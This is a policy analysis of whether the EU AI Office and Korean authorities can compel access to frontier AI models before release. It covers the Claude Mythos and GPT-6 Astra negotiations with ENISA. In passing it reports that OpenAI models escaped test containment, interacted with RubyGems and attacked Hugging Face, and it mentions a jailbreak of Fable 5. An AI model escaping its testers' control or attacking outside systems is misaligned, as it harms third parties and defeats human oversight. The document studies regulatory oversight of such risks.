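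The rule may also matter for the 2026 incidents. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, in which the company attributed "the broadest confirmed role" to a research model it used only internally. That wording suggests that other models took part. If OpenAI was already selling any of them in the EU, its tests of those models came after they were placed on the market, so Article 2(8) does not exempt those tests.

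### Dates in the Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which sets out what developers must do and when. Each signatory must write a safety framework that explains how it will assess and limit serious risks. The framework is due within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The developer runs lighter tests at chosen points during development. It must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and this normally includes evaluation by independent outsiders.

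The Code exempts a developer from outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The developer also selects the evaluators, and may choose either a government institute or a private firm.

The results go into a model report, which the signatory must give the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version, it can deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. So outsiders should have examined the model before its release, but the office may not see their full findings until three weeks after users get access. That is too late to inform the decision to release, though the report can still support a restriction or a recall.

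The Commission may already have applied the Act's reporting rules to models still in testing. In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit the incident report that the Act required. If that is right, either at least one duty applied while the models were still in testing, or some of the models were already on the market.

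### Three readings of an escape

The plainest wording supports Scannell's reading, which also gives developers a date they can identify in advance. But his reading gives the word "development" in Article 55 little effect. Its supporters can reply that the duty covers the development phase, although the office cannot enforce it until the model is on the market. On this account, a developer that places Heron on the market in September must be able to show that it dealt with the risks of developing it in the spring, and the office can check this from September onwards.

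An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," as quoted by Bot Mutiny. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. According to the official, this had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

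This position has practical appeal, because an attack by a model on a company in Paris does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. The Act's wording supports it less well. The definition of systemic risk mentions an effect on the EU market, but does so to describe how serious a risk must be. A model enters the market only when someone supplies it, and a company that has lost control of its model has not supplied it to the victim. The comparison with a virus is also awkward, because governments regulate laboratories before anything leaks, while the Act exempts research and development before a model is released.

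Even if a court accepted the official's position, the office would gain little power to test models before release. It could act only after a model had escaped and done damage in the EU. If a developer tested a model without such an incident, the office could not test it before launch, however dangerous it was.

Virkkunen's statement to Reuters that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models" is the broadest of the claims. It is largely right if it means that developers must eventually account for the whole life cycle. If it means that the office may examine a new model at any stage, it goes beyond the Act's text. That reading is also hard to reconcile with her own official's promise not to enforce during testing, since the office could hardly keep that promise while compelling access to models in that phase.

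Experts also disagree. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs, including access to models and independent evaluations. But he spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which does not settle whether the powers apply before then.

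As the law is worded, the AI Office probably cannot compel access to an entirely new model that its developer has kept to itself. It has a much stronger case for compelling access to a new version of a model already on sale. Only the Court of Justice can decide either point, and it can do so only if the Commission demands access and a developer contests the demand.

### Restricted release and internal use

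The EU power applies once a model is first supplied on the EU market, which can happen before a public launch. If Heron's maker gives the model to one bank in Frankfurt as a commercial partner, it appears to have placed Heron on the market, even if the bank pays nothing and no one else has access yet. The office could then demand access and might finish an evaluation before the general launch. Without a restricted release in the EU, the Act provides no such period for testing.

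The developer might call the arrangement a trial. That is plausible if testers use Heron free of charge for a few weeks and report faults, but much less plausible once the bank relies on it in its daily work.

If all the selected partners are in the United States, the developer has released the model without placing it on the EU market. It is less clear whether the model is on the EU market when an American partner lets its staff in Dublin use it, which is why the recipients of Claude Mythos mattered when the Commission negotiated for access. Under this rule, a cautious developer can also easily delay the office's examination by launching in Europe last. European regulators could then learn from what happened elsewhere, but foreign users could attack European networks with the model before the office could examine it.

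The office has the least time to act when a developer publishes a model's weights. Posting them on a website open to EU users places the model on the market, and only then does the office's power to demand access begin. An evaluation that starts that day may still produce useful warnings, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Purely internal use raises a different problem, because the Act's definition of putting into service covers a company's use of an AI *system* for its own purposes in the EU but does not mention models. A recital partly fills this gap by exempting a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to such a product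 or service or affects the rights of people in the Union.

Andrš argues that a company cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house, noting that AI developers increasingly use their own models to write software and carry out research. It is unclear whether an unreleased model that writes and checks the code of a chatbot sold in Europe is essential to providing that chatbot. A company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, only more slowly. That argument might no longer hold if the engineers came to depend on it.

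The same recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This sentence is the Act's strongest support for covering internal models. But a recital can only help interpret an article, so it cannot override the exclusion in Article 2(8). The recital also repeats that models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market are exempt. The OpenAI research model in the Hugging Face incident would be exempt if OpenAI used it only for research. OpenAI's claim to the exemption would be weaker if its staff also used the model for ordinary work on products.

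### Claims that the EU can test before release

When the office's powers took effect in August, Stan (2026) wrote in The Next Web article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". This is true if the developer agrees. It is also true of a model that selected European customers already have, if "release" means launch to the general public, and of a new version of a model already on sale, if the courts accept the Commission's guidelines. But the legal text does not support the claim for a new model that has not left the company, which is what most readers would understand the phrase to mean.

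A demand for access also does not delay a launch. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability where necessary and appropriate, but this requires a separate request under Article 93.

### Interim measures

Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a report by the Swiss site cash.ch. Under Article 5(3) of the regulation it adopted in July 2026, the European Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Of all the rules on general-purpose models, this one most clearly covers a model that has not yet been launched.

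The Commission must meet two conditions to use Article 5(3). The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. There must also be a prima facie infringement, meaning that the developer appears, on a first look at the evidence, to have broken the Act. So even if Heron could cripple a payment system, the Commission could not use Article 5(3) to stop its launch if its maker had met every duty that applied so far.

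What a developer can infringe before launch, and so how strong the measure is, depends on when the developer's obligations begin, which is disputed. On Scannell's reading, the developer can infringe little besides the duty to notify under Article 52, and perhaps not even that, so the measure could do almost nothing before launch. On the Commission's reading, the developer must already be assessing risks and protecting the model against theft and attack, so a careless test that let a model escape could itself be an infringement.

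The wording leaves open whether an infringement concerning one model could justify holding back another. If a company gave misleading answers about one model's safeguards, the Commission might argue that it could not trust what the company said about the model's successor. A court would probably want evidence that the successor was itself dangerous, because banning a product unconnected to the suspected infringement would look like punishment before any finding of guilt.

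A developer could also challenge the measure itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which authorise it to set out arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Keeping a product off the market goes well beyond setting procedures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability and that it needs an urgent power to make the later decision effective. That reply is weaker before release, because it is uncertain whether Article 93 applies then.

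An interim measure could give testers time but would not itself give them access to the model. The Commission could block the launch, demand access and lift the block if the results were reassuring. To do this, it needs to know that a launch is near, and the notification under Article 52 does not have to include a release date. The Commission may get a hint from the safety framework that signatories of the Code complete at least two weeks before launch, or from the AI Office's regular talks with developers. A company that has not signed the Code could release a model before the Commission knew the launch was near.

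### Tests of high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. It classes some systems as "high-risk" because of their use, for instance in recruitment, credit scoring or biometric identification. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, changed Article 75 to give the AI Office sole supervision of certain systems. According to Mondaq, these are systems built by the company that made the underlying model or by a firm in the same group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A new Article 75a allows the office to inspect a company's premises and interview people when it supervises these systems, which it cannot do under the rules for models.

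The Commission's Omnibus proposal, published in November 2025, also provided for tests before systems reach the market. The Commission was to organise these tests for high-risk systems that it alone supervises and that the Act already requires an outside body to check for compliance. It could delegate the tests to accredited inspection bodies and charge the developer.

Such a test differs from an evaluation of a frontier model because the examiner knows what the product is for and checks it against fixed requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. If a company used Heron to identify people from their faces, the examiner would check how often it picked the wrong person, but not whether it could also break into a bank's computer systems, since that is not part of its intended purpose. A frontier model has no single intended purpose, and the abilities that worry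 governments are often ones the developer did not set out to create. Most people also use such a model through a general assistant, which is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. Testing high-risk systems before they go on sale would therefore leave most frontier models untested.

### Proposals to close the gap

The Commission disputes that there is a gap. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reported. That month the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that she would bring the leading developers together to discuss how to pace the technology, but this places no duty on them.

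Benifei wants clearer rules that discourage irresponsible conduct without banning research, backed by fines large enough to deter. He also wants the AI Office to have more political backing, money and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act, but he points out that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and is using another. He suggests that regulators hold companies to their commitments under the Code and state what precautions they can require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the fault. Such a rule would protect outsiders during a test, which neither a recall nor a fine can do, but it would conflict with Article 2(8) because it would regulate the testing phase directly.

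A right to test models before release would require amending the Act. The natural starting point is the notification under Article 52, because the Commission then knows that a very capable model is coming. Legislators could let the power in Article 92 begin at that moment and exempt notified models from the exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63). They would also need to require notice of the planned release and a minimum period for testing. Otherwise, a developer could notify the Commission and release the model a few days later. Developers would object that officials would be examining unfinished models whose faults were still being corrected. Legislators could address this by limiting access to versions that the developer considers close to release, although an incident like the one at Hugging Face can happen earlier.

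The Commission's present plans rely on expertise and agreement. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen called testing models before their release "key to reducing risk" and announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate them, especially in cybersecurity. The Commission aims to have this new capacity in operation by 2027. Virkkunen also promised a blueprint for structured access, drawn up with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to help developers and European organisations settle who may use advanced models and on what terms. The blueprint is meant to support companies that share their models and does not oblige them to do so.

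## How the EU came to test Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and also had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both developers gave access by agreement. The Commission had been negotiating with Anthropic since the spring, when the AI Office could not yet demand anything, and the talks succeeded about five weeks after the office's powers took effect on 2 August. This timing only partly supports the view that the new powers led to the agreement with Anthropic.

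### From Anthropic's launch to its offer

Hardly any European authority could examine Mythos Preview when Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April. The Decoder reported that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not say whether they had discussed Mythos. Laura Caroli, a researcher who worked on drafting the AI Act, said the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. If it had, the company would have faced binding obligations.

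The Commission could therefore only negotiate. By 11 May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided saying whether it had asked for the model.

OpenAI had meanwhile approached the Commission and offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help Europe's institutions, utilities and other infrastructure defend themselves (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Regnier welcomed the offer and said a similar result with Anthropic would be ideal. He could not yet say who would receive the model, but named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's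 digital directorate as candidates.

The European Parliament also put pressure on Anthropic. In May, 30 members from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August if it wanted to operate in the EU. Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

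At the end of May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask for access, as Bloomberg reported in *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Participants use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them.

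But the two sides had not settled the terms. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that another issue was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

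Both the EU and Anthropic had reason to be careful. If ENISA ran Mythos on a European ministry's software, the ministry's code and a list of its unfixed flaws might pass through an American company's servers. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos because it feared misuse, and a poorly protected account at a European agency would have given attackers another way to reach the model.

### The American restrictions

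According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on 9 June and Fable 5, a related model, to the general public the same day. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off worldwide (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

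In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It argued that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order meant that Anthropic's consent was no longer enough. The Commission opened talks with the White House. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. The Next Web also wrote that the order had cut ENISA off from Mythos, but ENISA had probably been offered access without ever receiving it. Shortly after the offer, an ENISA official said the agency had no active access. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos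 access* (2026).

The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the department's letter said Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back in stages. Washington had first let Anthropic restore it to US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic was formally free to supply ENISA from the end of June, but it was still working with the US government on extending access to Mythos 5 beyond the approved group, as ICT Business reported in *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

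OpenAI faced some of the same pressure from the US government, which asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. ENISA still received GPT-5.6-Cyber sometime before September, as Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

### Access in September

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, "following our constructive engagement with Anthropic". The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that he also said the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier.

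The gaps in the table run from each model's first release, even if that release was restricted, to the Commission's confirmation on 10 September. ENISA may have received the models somewhat earlier, so the actual gaps may be shorter.

| Model | First release | ENISA's access | Gap | Known EU test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (restricted) | None known | – | None |
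| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 (restricted) | Confirmed 10 September | 93 days | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 (restricted) | Excluded as of 10 September | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Confirmed 10 September | 7 days | None |

The Next Web counts a five-month delay for Mythos from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. That is a fair measure of how long the EU waited to see any version, but Mythos 5 was not public until June. The American ban accounts for 18 of the 93 days. The negotiations also moved more slowly than model releases. Anthropic made its offer before it released Mythos 5, and a newer version was in use by the time ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

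The Commission did not say when ENISA got access to Astra. ENISA could in theory have had the model shortly before 3 September, but nobody has reported this, and The Next Web reported that access came within about a week after the launch. That is quick by comparison, but still too late to inform the decision to launch. ENISA's work on Mythos 5 is more likely to influence a release, because Anthropic had given that model only to approved partners and could still decide whether to offer it more widely.

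ENISA's findings will also depend on which version it received. The Next Web points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. If the safeguards are on, ENISA may mostly be measuring how often the model refuses. The same question arises for Astra.

### Whether the new powers helped

Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model, but no formal decision under it is publicly known. Regnier's phrase about constructive engagement describes an agreement. On 9 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

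Three days before that, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (Diário de Notícias). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) had described the office as investigating both companies, but Virkkunen's remarks suggest that it had not yet gone beyond written questions.

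The Commission seems unlikely to have adopted an access decision without announcing it. It must consult the AI Board first, so representatives of all the member states would have known it was planning an evaluation.

The choice of ENISA also suggests that the handover was not made under the AI Act. Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to evaluate models. ENISA is a separate agency, and Anthropic invited it to join a programme that the company runs. Article 55 lists developers' duties, although The Next Web credited it with letting regulators examine models and presented the handover as an early example of the Act at work. Nothing known about the arrangement would stop Anthropic from withdrawing ENISA's access or withholding the next version, as it withheld Mythos 5.1.

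The Commission could have tried to compel access in August. Anthropic might have replied that Mythos 5 was not on the EU market because only a small group of approved users had access. But Fable 5 was on sale there, and Engadget describes it as Anthropic's way of offering Mythos's capabilities to the public. If the two models came from the same large pre-training run, then under the Commission's guidelines they would count as one model that was already on the market. A court might have rejected that reading, but Anthropic could not be sure of winning, and it had a European business to protect.

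The timing is the best reason to think that the Commission's coming powers sped up the agreement. The Commission said in May that it would use the powers if necessary, and Anthropic made its offer later that month. Access came within six weeks of the powers taking effect, after months of talks that had produced none. A company that expects to face a regulator in August gains little by refusing it in June, particularly if an early agreement lets it negotiate the terms.

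The order of events fits the opposite view at least as well. Anthropic agreed in principle two months before the Commission could compel anything, and the reported obstacles after that were the security terms and the American restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, describes months of argument over the type and scope of access, and says foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved after Washington eased its restrictions. An EU fine could not have removed that obstacle. OpenAI made its offer in May too, under the same future law but without the long argument, which suggests that commercial rivalry and a wish to look cooperative also mattered.

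Mythos 5.1 is evidence against the view that the Commission's legal powers were decisive. The Commission gained the power to demand access a month before Anthropic launched the model, but ENISA still did not get access. Neither did UK AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview in the spring and has no power to compel access. Something other than European law therefore probably decided who could test Mythos 5.1. The most likely explanation is American policy, since the White House reportedly wanted its own authorities to test new models first.

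The powers probably gave Anthropic an extra reason to make an offer and finish the talks, but the public evidence does not show that they changed the date of the agreement. The Commission has not said whether pressure led to it. Letters and drafts from July and August would help to show whether the powers mattered. They did if Anthropic dropped its objections to particular terms soon after 2 August or if the Commission's letters mentioned Article 92, but not if the terms were ready in July and the company was waiting for Washington.

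It would also help to know when other foreign institutions received Mythos 5. If several agencies in countries without such a law received it in the same week as ENISA, American approval would be the better explanation. If only ENISA received it, or received it well before they did, the case for European pressure would be stronger.

### What the EU can do with access

Estimates of the AI Office's staff differ because they count different groups. The Decoder reported in April that the whole office had more than 125 staff, including a safety unit. It also reported that the office had struggled to hire in autumn 2025, with senior posts unfilled, rigid pay scales and recruitment so slow that candidates took other jobs. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies as enforcement began. The Next Web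 puts the enforcement team at 36, probably meaning the same group.

Only some of these people can be testing models, because the monitoring McNeil describes ranges from sexually explicit material and fake photographs to cyber threats against infrastructure, and much of it involves reading companies' documents. ENISA has the models, and AI Office staff add to its capacity only if the two bodies share the work.

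Outside contractors could do part of the testing, since the July regulation lets the Commission hire evaluators through ordinary procurement. Virkkunen has called for more evaluation capacity to be operating by 2027, which suggests that the Commission considers its present resources insufficient, even with contractors.

The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment, citing heise. These facilities might shorten the next negotiation, because the Commission could decide in advance, for all developers, how to protect both the model and the EU's systems. That question caused much of the summer's delay. The Commission has not given details of the facilities or of the model versions it would test there.

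Hungary has proposed an alternative, placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Teams that worked there during development could see a model before its release, whereas ENISA did not see any version of Mythos before release. But for an entirely new model, the teams would need the company's consent, because the current AI Act probably does not cover the development phase.

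Martino Lena considers access necessary but insufficient. Developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose that these are their own decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. Her point also applies to ENISA, which could repeat a developer's cyber test and get the same score without knowing why the company considered that score acceptable.

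In October ENISA was also testing models from the French developer Mistral to see how well they find, repair and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). If ENISA gives all three companies' models the same tasks, it can judge whether Mythos and Astra are unusually dangerous or merely the best known. These tests cover only hacking, but the AI Office also supervises other systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, on which a cybersecurity agency has no particular expertise.

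Neither ENISA nor the AI Office is known to have published results for Mythos 5 or Astra. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that ENISA's 2026 assessment of cybersecurity in the Union describes Mythos as a substantial advance and keeps the EU's threat level at "substantial". That rating does not yet account for AI because ENISA is still evaluating AI's effect. The rating covers the two years to July 2026, a period that ended before the Commission confirmed access to either model.

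It is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem. The agency cannot restrict a model under the AI Act. It could pass its findings to the AI Office, if the terms of access allow it, and the office could open its own investigation. The Commission would then have to decide whether to use its power of compulsion, which it had avoided using to get the model.

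## Korea: safety duties in law, testing by agreement

Korea has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to require access to a model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves testing to Korea AISI, which cannot require developers to hand over their models. The Act lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate companies and demand information from developers, though probably not a working model. The ministry has put off most investigations until at least January 2027.

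### Provisions that could support a test

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD. It amended the Act a year later, before the law took effect. The changes included a wider mandate for the national AI committee, a definition of training data and a legal basis for AI research institutes (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*). The articles that could support a government test keep their original numbers in the current text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). In May 2026 the ministry proposed changes to the enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) describes measures on public purchasing, start-up funding and help for people with poor access to AI, but none on testing models.

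| Provision | Who uses it | What triggers it | What it covers | Use before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, Korea AISI | The institute | Its own research plans or a developer's offer | Any model it can obtain | With the developer's consent |
| Article 30, verification and certification | The developer, with support from the ministry | The developer's choice | What the developer submits | With the developer's consent |
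| Article 32, safety duties | The developer, which reports to the minister | Training with at least 10^26 operations, plus two other conditions | The developer's own risk assessment and safety measures | Probably for Korean developers, doubtful for foreign ones |
| Article 40, investigations | The minister | A possible breach, including one that an outsider reports | Data and inspections, with no clear right to run a model | Only if a duty already applies |
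| Corrective and suspension orders | The minister | A breach or a threat to safety | The company's conduct or its service | Only if a duty already applies |

Korea AISI is slightly older than the Act and was a follow-up to the AI summit that Seoul hosted in May 2024. The Korea Times (2024) reported that it would lead Korean research on risks such as misuse and loss of control, and connect companies with universities and research institutes. Article 12 later gave Korea AISI a statutory basis.

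*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, summarises the institute's tasks under Article 12 as analysing risks, developing standards and techniques for evaluating safety, and cooperating with other countries. These tasks are broad enough to cover testing an unreleased model that a developer offers, but they give the institute no right to obtain one.

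Article 30 supports voluntary verification and certification. The minister provides information and administrative help, and can contribute to smaller companies' costs. Article 24 also lets national and local governments set up sites where companies can test and validate new technology. A developer could use either route before a launch, and a certificate might help it win customers, but a company that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to take part.

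The Act involves the ministry before launch in one other situation, when a company is unsure whether its product is "high-impact AI" and asks the ministry. Companies must check this before deployment, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act's definition, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), covers systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as drinking water, medical devices, loan decisions and school assessment. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, with more time for complex cases. Officials classify the product by its intended use and do not test what the underlying model can do. A general-purpose model does not count as high-impact merely because it is powerful.

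### The duty on the largest models

Article 32 comes closest to regulating frontier models specifically. It requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) responded to the ministry's draft rules on how companies should carry out these duties.

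The duty applies only if the AI meets all the conditions in the decree. Its training must have used at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its developer must have built it with the most advanced technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and basic rights.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that in January the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry had said the same about the computing threshold when it presented the draft decree, though it expected larger models to follow. The January statement came before Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, so it does not establish whether the duty applies to any model now. Outsiders can often only estimate how much computing power a developer has used, so the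 ministry may need the developer's own figures to find out.

Article 32 may apply before release, depending partly on how the phrase "life cycle" is read. BSA reads it as including development and training, and objects that this burdens companies that get involved only later. On that reading, a Korean developer would have to start assessing its model before launch, once the model met the conditions. But the condition on advanced technology refers to AI that a company has "built and operated" using that technology. A developer could argue that it isn't operating a model it has only tested. The ministry could answer that running a model for the company's own staff also counts as operating it.

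The Act is harder to apply to foreign developers before release. It applies abroad where an AI system affects users or markets in Korea, as Cooley explains. A model that OpenAI is still testing in California has no Korean users, and its effect on the Korean market is hard to identify unless it escapes OpenAI's control and attacks a Korean company. So before release, the duty is most likely to apply to Korean developers, whose models are probably less likely to meet the threshold than those of the large American companies.

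Even a developer that must comply early produces documents about its own work. The deadlines BSA discusses in its submission all concern incidents, and none requires a company to submit its risk assessment before a launch. If the ministry did receive the assessment in time, it could see which dangers the developer had considered and how it had tested for them, but it could not check the results by testing the model.

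The ministry's draft also covers companies that adapt somebody else's model. An operator takes on all the duties in Article 32 if it makes a "substantial change" that brings the AI within the rule. Operations used for fine-tuning count towards the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and a Korean company then trains it further with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If the other conditions are met, the Korean company must assess risks across the whole life cycle. The original developer has no duties under the article because its model stayed below the threshold.

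BSA points out that the company making the change may know nothing about the original training data or earlier test results. It wants the ministry to define a substantial change and limit such a company's duties to the risks its own changes create. This lack of knowledge also matters for testing, because an official trying to trace a dangerous ability to its source would be questioning the company least able to explain it. Anyone with the published weights can still test the model thoroughly.

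The draft requires a company to file a first report within 24 hours of learning of a safety incident. A report on its initial response follows within seven days of that first report, and a full account within 15 days. An incident is a fault or similar problem in the AI that turns a risk into reality or seriously harms public safety. If a model escaped from a test and damaged a Korean company's systems, the developer might have to report it even if the model was not on sale. BSA wants to limit the duty to incidents that the company has confirmed and that cause harm such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would reduce trivial reports, but it could also exclude an escape that a company stopped before it caused serious harm. Reports of such escapes would help officials judge how well developers control their tests.

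### Investigations, orders and fines

Article 40 gives the minister the power to investigate AI companies. Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported that the ministry added the clause at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, days before the bill left committee. It also reported concern that the Assembly was moving too fast. The clause became one of the most disputed in the Act.

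Companies objected most to how easily an investigation could begin. An outsider's report that AI-generated content lacked the required label might be enough. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported a warning that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. The newspaper also reported that the draft decree would let officials skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence, or if the complainant was seeking personal gain or trying to obstruct official work.

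ITIF describes Article 40 as authority to demand data and carry out inspections. ITIF asked the ministry to demand only what officials strictly need to check compliance, such as records of how a company manages risks, and to protect trade secrets. Neither ITIF nor Cooley mentions a power to query a model, run tests on it or switch off its safeguards.

The ministry might argue that a model's weights, or its answers to test questions, are "data", but this would stretch the power a long way. A developer could say that the Korean Assembly would have specified such access if it had wanted officials to evaluate models, as the EU's legislators did by naming programming interfaces and source code. The ministry would also have to say which breach it was investigating, and a general wish to know whether a new model is dangerous would not be enough.

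The minister, not Korea AISI, holds the power to investigate. Article 39 of the Act, on delegating authority and entrusting tasks, might allow the ministry to bring in the institute as a technical adviser. The institute could then help officials understand a developer's test records, but it could hardly gain wider access to the model than the minister has.

If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to correct it. According to Cooley, it can also suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension could hurt a large company far more than a fine, since the company would lose its Korean customers while it lasted. Before release there is no service to suspend, but the ministry could still order a Korean developer to carry out a missing risk assessment, provided Article 32 already applied.

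The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. Sources differ on whether a company can be fined for refusing an inspection. Cooley says it can, but *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists only failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative and disobeying the minister's orders. Jie's report fits IAPP's list better, because the government told her that the ministry would first issue a corrective order and fine only companies that ignored it.

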